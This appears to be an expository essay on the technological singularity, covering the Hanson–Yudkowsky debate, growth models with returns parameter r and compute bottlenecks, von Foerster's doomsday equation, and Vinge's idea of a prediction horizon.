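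Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. It plans to improve them in private until it can outcompete whole industries. He asked what it would take for an investor to believe such a plan. He then compared UberTool with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's group developed the mouse and early forms of hypertext, but it did not take over the computer industry. Other people copied its ideas and added their own.

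Hanson concluded that innovations usually spread, because companies buy one another's products, hire one another's staff and imitate what works. A project that tried to do everything itself would lose the benefit of others' discoveries. He also looked at the largest changes in growth on record, the beginnings of farming and of industry. Each raised the growth rate greatly, but no single farm or factory ended up with most of the gains. He thought forecasts should start from such cases, because abstractions untested against past events are easy to get wrong.

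Yudkowsky replied that past cases such as farming and industry lacked the most important feature, because they changed what people could do but not their brains. An AI that rewrote its own code would be changing the thing that makes the improvements. He preferred older examples, such as the first molecule that could copy itself, whose descendants took over the planet without sharing anything with competitors. He also doubted that AI projects could trade improvements as easily as companies trade goods, because part of one mind's design might be useless in a different one.

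The Engelbart case is good evidence against the general claim that tools for improving tools lead to dominance. It does not refute Yudkowsky, because improvement in Engelbart's laboratory still depended on people, who learn slowly. But Yudkowsky's case for a single winner needs more than fast self-improvement. If several projects improve at the same rate and one is a month ahead, how far ahead it gets depends on how much progress a month brings at that rate and on how quickly the others can copy it. Growth could be explosive worldwide without putting any one project in charge.

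Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky narrowed the question to what he proposed was the key issue, returns on cognitive reinvestment. Someone invests computing power or better algorithms and gets mental work. That work then produces faster computers, larger artificial brains or better designs, which can do more mental work. The return is how much each round yields compared with what went into it. He treated the dispute between local and distributed explosions as a separate problem, so a reader could agree with him about returns and with Hanson about who would benefit.

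Yudkowsky looked for evidence about returns in the evolution of human ancestors, in Moore's law and in the history of chess programs. He did not think any of these cases could simply be extended to AI. Moore's law, for example, describes how chips improve over time when humans do the research at human speed. It would look different if the researchers ran on the chips they were designing. He suggested that each side should write down the return curves it assumes and say which ones the historical record rules out.

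### When growth speeds up

Researchers have since written down one such curve, which assumes that S = R^r. Here R is the total research effort put into AI software so far, and S is the level of the software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do when running it. Units are chosen so that R and S both equal 1 when AI takes over all the research. The exponent r is the returns parameter, which means that each time R doubles, S doubles r times.

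If AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S, so dR/dt = cS for some constant c. Differentiating S = R^r gives dS/dt = rR^(r−1)·cS, and dividing by S gives a growth rate of crR^(r−1). Since R = S^(1/r), this equals crS^(1−1/r). Each doubling of S therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r). The growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, which makes growth exponential, and falls if r is below 1.

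In the table, the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. For any r above 1, the equation has a finite-time singularity.

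A chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if k is below 1, but software goes on improving without limit even if r is below 1, though its percentage growth rate falls. At r = 0.8, for example, S eventually grows in proportion to the fourth power of time. Nothing abrupt happens at r = 1 either. Ten doublings take about five years and two months if r is 0.99, and about four years and ten months if it is 1.01. Forecasts over a few years depend much more on how fast the first doubling is, and on how far r is from 1, than on whether r is above or below 1.

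The equation also makes Hanson's objection more precise. If r is 1.2, total effort must rise from 1 to about 1.78 to raise S from 1 to 2, and to about 3.17 to raise S to 4. The second doubling needs about 1.8 times as much work as the first, so improvements do get harder to find. But software that is twice as good does twice as much work per day, so the second doubling is still quicker. Rising difficulty prevents this acceleration only if each doubling needs at least twice as much work as the one before.

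### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He holds that a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence, and that the growth it assumes would have to continue for a long time. He gives four reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole, physical resources run out, and large gains in computing often produce only modest gains in performance.

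One of his examples of ideas becoming harder to find comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Productivity per researcher fell sharply, but r in the equation was still about 5, well above 1. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. There was no explosion because denser chips did not themselves do the research.

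His point about performance is harder to answer. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, roughly linear improvement has required exponential growth in computing power. If intelligence works the same way, software efficiency could double many times and make AI systems only somewhat more capable. Chalmers similarly conceded that an argument that works for one measure of intelligence will fail for a logarithmic version of it. He responded by choosing measures that match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but the ordinary meaning gives no way to tell whether one AI is twice as intelligent as another.

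People who model r can partly avoid the problem, because their S measures how much research the software can do, not how intelligent it is. A thousandfold gain might mean a thousand times as many copies of the same AI researcher running on the same chips, so growth in S can speed up even if no single copy becomes much cleverer. But in the equation, a thousand copies count as a thousand researchers, which is right only if they don't duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment.

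Thorstad's demand for sustained growth seems too strong for most practical purposes. An explosion that ended after ten doublings would hardly count as a singularity, but it could still leave people very little time to react. Chalmers made a similar point when the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. He replied that his second premise requires only a small, finite extension. He added that even if AI came close to the limits of good algorithms, it could still do in a second what took hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists years.

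### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how many times software in some field has doubled in efficiency with how many times total research effort has doubled over the same period. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. Both numbers are uncertain, because companies don't publish how many people work on algorithms and the measured rate of progress depends on the task used to measure it.

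The chess program Stockfish has unusually good records, because volunteers test each proposed change in public. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) estimates its r at about 0.8, which would mean slowing growth. The paper's estimates for some other kinds of software are above 1, but they are based on poorer data. Stockfish may also be a bad guide to AI research as a whole, since a mature chess program has less room for improvement than a young technology.

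Two papers from the research organisation Forethought apply such estimates to AI that has taken over AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) argued that software progress could well accelerate even if the number of chips stayed fixed. They considered the objection that training a new model takes months, however quickly AI systems generate ideas. They replied that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs, which would slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it.

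In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also included a limit on how efficient software can become, which is like a finite supply of fuel and is missing from most talk of explosions. They estimated a chance of about 60% that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten.

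Those probabilities depend heavily on judgement. The range for r includes both ends of the table above, from a process lasting about 9,000 years to one lasting 15 months. A central estimate of 1.2 is a reason to take acceleration seriously, but the data behind it do not rule out 0.8. The value of r would also probably fall as researchers approached the limits of what better software can do, so growth could accelerate at first and later slow, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking improvements.

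### Compute as a bottleneck

Past research effort included computing power as well as people, and both grew together. If AI systems multiplied the supply of researchers while the number of chips stayed the same, the extra researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. The futurist Max More made this point in the same 1998 discussion as Hanson, writing that a mind would still have to carry out experiments and wait for their results, however fast it thought.

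Economists describe such cases by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power without limit. If it is below 1, even an infinite number of researchers would speed up progress only by a fixed factor, whose size depends strongly on the elasticity. In a standard model where the two inputs start out equally important, the maximum speed-up is twofold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 32-fold if it is about 0.83. A bottleneck could therefore rule out an explosion almost entirely or leave room for a large one.

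Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two were substitutes, which would allow an explosion. They then accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as the best models grow. With that change, they estimated from the same data that the two were complements, meaning that a shortage of one holds back the other, and that the bottleneck was severe.

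The disagreement is over whether small experiments are enough. If a new idea has to be tested at nearly the full size of the latest model, a fixed stock of chips allows only a few tests a year, and thousands of brilliant AI researchers would have to queue for them. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments, each gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson has argued for the second view, and has added that better researchers would choose more informative experiments. He also distrusts estimates from ordinary industries, because no industry has ever multiplied its skilled workers a thousandfold while its equipment stayed the same.

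For the same reason, data from four companies over ten years can't settle the matter. The companies hired more people and bought more chips together throughout that period. An explosion in software alone would require the supply of researchers to soar while the number of chips barely changed, and none of the four companies had experienced that.

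## Singularity as a point where growth becomes infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value or stops varying smoothly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. A hyperbolic growth curve has a finite-time singularity, meaning that it goes to infinity as it approaches a finite time.

A formula can become infinite without anything in the world becoming infinite. The formula for the neutron count in a subcritical pile, 1/(1 − k), has a singularity at k = 1. Fermi's team took the pile past that value, and nothing became infinite. The formula gives the level at which the count settles, so it doesn't apply when k is 1 or more, because the count then never settles. Replotting can also remove a singularity. If x = 1/(T − t), then x becomes infinite at date T, but 1/x falls in a straight line to zero.

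### Ulam's phrase

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word "singularity" to human history decades before Vinge did. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article about his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not continue.

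This passage is about technology in general, with no mention of machines that improve themselves, though people often cite it as the first prediction of an AI singularity. The mistake is understandable, since von Neumann gave a lecture in 1949 on automata that build more complex ones. Ulam also mentions the work on automata in his article, but he doesn't connect it with the singularity or make clear who chose that word.

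"Essential singularity" also has a technical meaning in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. The function 1/z has a milder kind of singularity at zero, called a pole, because its size grows without limit from whichever direction z approaches. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero, and its behavior nearby depends on the direction. It grows without limit as z approaches zero through the positive numbers and shrinks to zero as z approaches through the negative numbers. Along the imaginary axis, its size stays at 1 while its value circles faster and faster. In this technical sense, the phrase would suggest very different outcomes from nearby starting points, not just infinite growth.

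Nothing in the article shows that Ulam meant this, and "essential" may just mean "fundamental". But a technical allusion is possible, because he was writing for mathematicians. On the next page he also describes von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from complex analysis, which means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Either way, Ulam gave no equation or date.

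### The doomsday equation

Two years later, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot offered both. Their paper in *Science*, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", was named for the date on which human population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Biologists usually assume that a population's growth rate falls as numbers rise, because animals compete for food and space, and this leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster's team argued that, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, people can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population might then be better at overcoming natural hazards, so its growth rate might rise with its size. They let the rate be proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and k is a constant (unrelated to the k of nuclear physics). Solving the equation gives a curve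 that becomes infinite at a date t₀.

The team fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7%. The authors calculated that Charlemagne, with the data available in his day, could have predicted the same doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the equation does less well. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe, as the authors cheerfully pointed out.

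The date was much less precise than the title suggested, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Even without that margin, 2026.87 covers about four days in mid-November. In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact date was a joke, chosen because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

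The table compares the equation with United Nations figures, in billions of people.

| Year | Equation | UN figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

The world had about 8.3 billion people when the day came. That figure comes from extending the UN projection for July, which Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reproduces along with a growth rate of 0.83% a year. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects slightly fewer for July, 8.2 billion.

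For three decades the equation had underestimated the world's population. A 1987 follow-up in *Science*, listed by Umpleby, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, while Sandberg dates the break to 1970. The dates may differ because the first reflects the size of the population and the second its growth rate. According to Statistics Times' *World population* (2025), the growth rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963, when the equation gave about 1.5%. The rate then fell, but the population was so far above the equation's prediction that the prediction took about thirty years to overtake it. Anyone who looked only at the total population would have thought growth was still accelerating long after the acceleration had stopped.

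The growth rate fell because people chose to have fewer children, a possibility that Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts today's birth rate at roughly half that of 1960. Cohen is right about the equation, which has no term for such a decision, but his criticism is less fair to von Foerster and his co-authors, because they ended their paper by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time.

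Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the original paper with von Foerster, who meant it partly as a tongue-in-cheek warning to act on population growth before the planet's limits stopped it. TIME magazine's report on the paper also noted that he did not really expect an infinite population. The equation had matched the data for about a hundred generations but stopped matching within two. Its earlier fit could not show how long the cause of the acceleration would last.

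### What drives the curve

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a cause for this growth, based on two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits how many people the world can support, so better technology soon leads to a larger population. The second is that a larger population produces more inventions, because it has more potential inventors and everyone can use the same idea at once.

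In Sandberg's version of the model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population L. Because people live at subsistence level, the population's growth rate is a fixed multiple of technology's. The population therefore follows the hyperbolic equation dL/dt = cL², where c is a constant. Von Foerster's fit implies almost the same equation, with an exponent of 2.01 instead of 2.

Kremer found that population growth was roughly proportional to population over most of history. He also found that, among societies with no technological contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. The second finding is better evidence for the mechanism than a close fit to one curve, though there are only a handful of such isolated societies to compare.

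The model also helps explain the change in the 1960s. If richer people have fewer children, better technology no longer brings a proportionate increase in the number of inventors, and Kremer's first assumption fails. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) argues that this broke the loop and that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers. Whether AI can do this is a question about AI research, which two thousand years of population data don't help answer.

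Ray Solomonoff had already described a loop of this kind, with machines in place of children, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). He called the date at which his equations diverge the "infinity point". Beneath the simple pattern of ever shorter doublings lies a model with two parts, which Sandberg sets out. Let C be the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let it start at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on AI. Then dC/dt = Rx, because spending buys machine researchers, and the growth rate of x is AC, because more researchers improve computers faster. Together these give

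dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

Because of the squared term, C becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose the power a dollar buys initially doubles every four years. If R = 1, which is enough at first to add machines equivalent to the whole human community every year, the singularity comes after between four and five years. With a hundredth of the money, it comes after a little over 21 years, which is less than five times as long.

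The time runs from the arrival of machines with near-human ability, which a modern transcriber's summary of Solomonoff's milestones puts anywhere from 2022 to 2076. So the model has an infinity point but, unlike von Foerster's, no calendar date for it. It also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the growth rate of computing power, an assumption open to Hanson's objection that improvements get harder.

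In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic equation to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. He included random shocks, which produced a range of possible futures. In the median one, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman thought this showed that steady growth was a poor description of the long run and that the world economy might be unstable in either direction, but he did not take the infinity literally. His equation handles uncertainty better than von Foerster's, but its evidence is less independent than it may look, because estimates of ancient output rest largely on estimates of ancient population.

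### Steep curves that stay finite

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has done more than almost anyone to popularise the singularity, but his growth curves never reach infinity. In the simplest version of his model, as Sandberg presents it, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. If the computing power available for research also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The resulting double exponential is extremely steep but finite on every date. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every decade passes 65,000 after forty years and has 309 digits after a century.

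A plain exponential has no special point at which it turns upwards, because any stretch of it looks like any other of the same length once the vertical axis is rescaled. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, therefore can't come from the shape of the curve. He chose a level of machine intelligence that he considered transformative and extended the curve until it reached that level.

Small changes to the assumptions can introduce a singularity. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried several growth equations for knowledge X, starting at X = 1. If the relative growth rate of X is 1 + ln X, X grows double exponentially, but if the rate is 1 + (ln X)², X becomes infinite in finite time. The second equation gives slower growth until X has nearly tripled, so someone fitting early data could easily choose the wrong one. Sandberg notes that Kurzweil's model would have a singularity if the computing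 power available for research rose with knowledge instead of following a fixed exponential.

In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil judged infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential. Some economists have made a similar argument about the equation dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is knowledge and g and φ are constants. Knowledge becomes infinite on some future date if φ is above 1, and must have started from nothing on some past date if φ is below 1. These economists reject both results as implausible, which leaves only φ = 1, where growth is exponential.

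Sandberg objects that a model needn't hold for ever to be useful. This seems right. If φ = 1.001 and knowledge now grows at 2% a year, the singularity is 50,000 years away, which is no reason to reject the equation as a description of the next century. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity contain singularities too, and physicists treat these as limits on where the theories apply. The main test of a growth model should be how well it fits measured growth.

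### A change of regime

If the equation describes growth well but infinite growth is impossible, growth must stop following the equation before the predicted date. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study crashes and other sudden failures in complex systems, made this their main interpretation in 2001. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they call singularities "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that foreshadow a "change of regime".

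Johansen and Sornette fitted world population, economic output and financial data to powers of the time remaining before a critical date, which they put at around 2052. They also allowed the power to be a complex number, which adds oscillations that become faster as the date approaches. The idea came from physical processes such as the failure of materials under stress, which can show this pattern before the break. Johansen and Sornette concluded that the present era would end irreversibly, and that more innovation of the familiar kind could not prevent this because innovation feeds the growth that leads to the singularity.

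This is a more sensible reading than literal infinity, but it leaves open what the new regime would be. The oscillations also add parameters to the curve, which can make it fit past data more closely without improving its forecasts. The population record only partly supports the interpretation. Von Foerster's equation did foreshadow a change of regime, but the change was a gradual slowdown that began more than sixty years before the critical date.

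In a model by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues, cities avoid the singularity in a different way, through repeated innovation. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so in the model they grow faster than exponentially towards a finite-time singularity. The researchers expected resources to run short first, after which growth would reverse and the city would eventually collapse. A big enough innovation resets the process and allows another burst of growth. But each burst starts from a larger city and is shorter than the last, so the innovations have to come faster and faster.

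### What people mean by the word

The table lists Sandberg's nine meanings of "technological singularity", with some of the people and organisations he associates with each.

| Meaning | Associated with |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth of technology | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more | Gary Flake |
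| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | the Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon: nobody can foresee what follows | Vinge |
| Phase transition: a shift to new forms of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin |
| Complexity disaster: growing interconnection ends in a crisis | Sornette, West |
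| Inflexion point: growth begins to slow | Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress in finite time | "Few, if any" |

Only the last meaning is the mathematical one. Sandberg names the physicist Frank Tipler as a possible exception to "few, if any". Tipler predicted an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe, but the minds in that universe would experience the approach to the end as lasting for ever, so from their point of view nothing would become infinite in a finite time.

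The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford raised the question with Vinge in the 1998 published discussion, to which Hanson and More also contributed. He objected that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term. He had in mind glitches, power failures and resistance from the people left behind.

Whether resistance prevents a singularity depends on how fast the resistance grows. The hyperbola dx/dt = 0.25x², starting from x = 1, reaches infinity after four years. Subtracting a resistance of 0.05x delays this by less than six months, because the squared term soon becomes much larger. Subtracting 0.001x³ instead removes the singularity, and x levels off at 250. Benford was right that some resistive term can always prevent infinity, but a small linear term only delays it. Even without a singularity, growth to 250 times the starting value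 would still be an enormous change.

Another participant, Peter McCluskey, complained about the word "singularity". He thought the idea helped people expect change to follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, but that the word's mathematical associations encouraged those with apocalyptic leanings to imagine an instant jump. He suggested renaming it "the transcendence" or "the transcension".

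Vinge agreed with Benford that his version of the singularity did not imply that anything became infinite, and told McCluskey that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. He liked the term "the transcendence", although he worried about its religious overtones. He explained that he had borrowed "singularity" from general relativity to suggest a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description.

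## Singularity as a limit on prediction

In general relativity, gravity is a curvature of space and time. A gravitational singularity, such as the one at the centre of a black hole, is a place where the equations give an infinite curvature, and most physicists think the equations no longer apply there. A black hole also has an event horizon, a surface from behind which no light or other signal can escape. People who write about AI often use the two terms interchangeably, but a horizon only stops outsiders from observing what is behind it and doesn't stop physicists from calculating what happens there.

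Physicists can work out what happens behind a black hole's horizon, even though nobody outside can see it, because general relativity applies there just as it does outside. For example, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy has about 4.3 million times the mass of the Sun, and somebody who fell into it would reach the singularity at most 67 seconds after crossing the horizon.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked in *The event horizon's involved, but the singularity is committed* why a black hole that has either an event horizon or a singularity should also have the other. Roger Penrose had proved part of the answer in 1965. He showed that, under fairly general conditions, a singularity must form once matter has collapsed so far that even outward-pointing light falls inwards. Outside black holes, the two can occur separately. The singularity that the equations give for the big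 bang has no event horizon around it. And because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, very distant galaxies are beyond an event horizon, so the light they emit today will never reach us, but there need not be a singularity there.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge combined the singularity with the horizon. In the 1983 *Omni* piece he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, where the singularity is, but called it "impenetrable", which fits the horizon better. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, also combines the two. It defines the Singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded" and describes science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future".

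Vinge's limit on prediction began as a problem in writing fiction. In a passage from *Omni*, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he explained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. By 1993 he thought even interplanetary empires lay in a future that writers could no longer imagine. But a novelist has to invent particular machines, people and events. A government deciding whether to permit a project may need only rough odds of disaster, which it could perhaps estimate even when the future is too obscure for a novel.

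The 1993 paper also contains images with quite different implications. Vinge called the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", which describes its speed. He also compared it to a shock wave. He wrote that new ideas had once taken decades to spread and now seemed to take about eighteen months, so the Singularity was moving closer "like the shock in a compressible flow" as people accelerated through the critical speed.

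An aircraft flying slower than sound sends pressure waves ahead of it, which move the air aside before the aircraft arrives. Above the speed of sound, no wave can run ahead, and the air's pressure jumps in a very thin layer called a shock. The shock in front of a blunt object does move closer as the object speeds up, so Vinge's sentence about this is correct, though the magazine version of the paper, *Technological Singularity*, omits it. Yet engineers can calculate the state of the air behind the shock, because mass, momentum and energy are conserved across it. If air meets a shock head-on at twice the speed of sound, its pressure rises 4.5-fold and its density 2.7-fold. An abrupt change can therefore arrive without warning and still have predictable results.

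Vinge's last image is an avalanche. He wrote that even the largest starts with something small, so people are free to influence how the Singularity begins although they can't prevent it. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had used "singular point" in a similar sense in the nineteenth century. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes Maxwell's examples, which include a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark that sets fire to a forest. At such a point, a deviation too small to notice determines the outcome, which makes prediction impossible. People therefore have the most influence when they are least able to foresee its effects, so they can't make much use of it. Vinge admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

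### The argument from greater minds

Without the images, Vinge's argument is that minds greater than ours will drive events, that we cannot model such minds, and that we therefore cannot predict what will follow.

steven0461, in *Event Horizon Thesis*, gives a common argument for the second premise: if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you have to play chess at its level. However, spectators who can't foresee a single move can often foresee the result. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99%. As the gap grows, the stronger player's moves become harder for the weaker one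 to anticipate, but the winner becomes easier to name.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes trying to get the whole argument examined in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good and Minsky were invited but did not comment. Vinge answered the comments, and an open discussion followed for two weeks on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

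Michael Nielsen, a physicist, doubted the first premise because very intelligent machines might neither want to dominate everything that people care about nor be able to. He pointed out that humans and bacteria could both be called the Earth's dominant species, because they occupy different niches. Max More added that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. His argument is strongest for a single machine, and he acknowledged that large numbers of them could change the world faster. Nielsen's argument offers limited reassurance, since people clear forests for farmland even though the animals there don't compete with them for dominance.

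Hanson disputed the second premise. Vinge had said that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, not because they rank some number of levels below us. He argued that people have general language and several sciences of mind, and that groups of people already understand things no individual does. He expected a view of the future that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than one that ends at a wall.

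On the email list, Hal Finney went further and argued that even insects predict people fairly well, at the level of detail that matters to the insects. A butterfly flees large animals, and this is also the right response to people, who do sometimes catch butterflies. We might likewise get a few simple things right about posthumans. But a butterfly's instincts help it avoid nets, not insecticides, and the largest threats to its survival come from human plans it cannot represent.

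Nielsen also argued that Vinge's conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. A forecast can be useful without being certain, as long as it identifies some futures as more probable than others, and physics can rule some futures out. A superintelligence would be most unlikely to send signals faster than light, and it could not build a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists discovered the second limit in 1982 using principles they had known since the 1920s, so people may find more such limits without any new physics. Computer science also provides limits. For example, mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve every case of a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which is to find the output of a logic circuit from a description that may be vastly shorter than the circuit.

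Assumed limits are a less reliable guide. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but haven't proved to be. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Nielsen conceded that his constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions.

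### If nothing can be known

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that "the singularity" combined three separate claims, which he called verticality (an extremely steep rise in the speed of progress), superintelligence, and unpredictability. If the first two came true but the third did not, it would be unclear whether a singularity had happened.

He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. It is a very strong claim that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, and not merely that we lack it now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. They would also have no grounds for alarm. Vinge's own paper is less strict, since it discusses human extinction as a possible outcome and describes minds that copy and merge parts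 of themselves.

Bostrom suggested using a superintelligence's goals to predict what it would bring about. If its creators choose its values, one could identify who is likely to build it and what they want, then work out what sort of world would best satisfy those wants. This resembles predicting the winner of a chess game without predicting the moves. He assumed that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Much of AI alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, is now about avoiding that mistake, so Bostrom's method works best if people have already solved that problem.

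Sandberg observed that many discussions end with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as religious believers appeal to the will of God. He also thought that the more mystical versions of the idea made people feel helpless.

In his contribution to the symposium, Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't model the Singularity. He still answered "Yes" to the question of whether it would be a good thing, because superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is good. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this but replied that many successful ideologies have made the same kind of claim, telling their followers that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true.

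### Vinge's retreat

Vinge wrote that, in his experience, people had mostly doubted that machines could ever match human minds. The symposium's participants objected more often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He restated the claim more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's. It would coordinate a far larger unconscious system and seem to us like somebody with extraordinarily good intuition. People could imagine such a creature fairly well, even if they couldn't follow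 how it reached its conclusions.

He also said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if there was a soft take-off. This is almost the reverse of what the wall metaphor implies. It is also hard to see why speculation should be so important only in a slow transition. In a fast one, people would have no time to think once it had begun, so they would have to work out anything useful beforehand.

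Hanson told the email list he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". He thought they still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that their descendants a billion years from now might be very hard to envision, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Nine days later, Hanson gave up trying to focus the discussion. He wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that the dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. This milder claim is easier to defend than the claim that the future is unknowable, but it is much less useful for planning. A person living in 1700 would also have found most twentieth-century technology qualitatively less understandable than earlier advances.

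### The schools and the institute

In 2007, Yudkowsky distinguished three singularity schools and identified the event horizon school as the original one, with Vinge as its advocate. Its moderate version held only that the future would be far weirder than most science fiction. Yudkowsky listed himself under the intelligence explosion school. He objected to people who mashed the schools into "Singularity paste", and to what he called a dreaded fourth meaning, in which readers of second-hand reports conclude only that some nerds expect an unspecified huge event. He wanted any use of the word to come with premises and a conclusion, so he would not count the bare claim that the singularity is near as a thesis.

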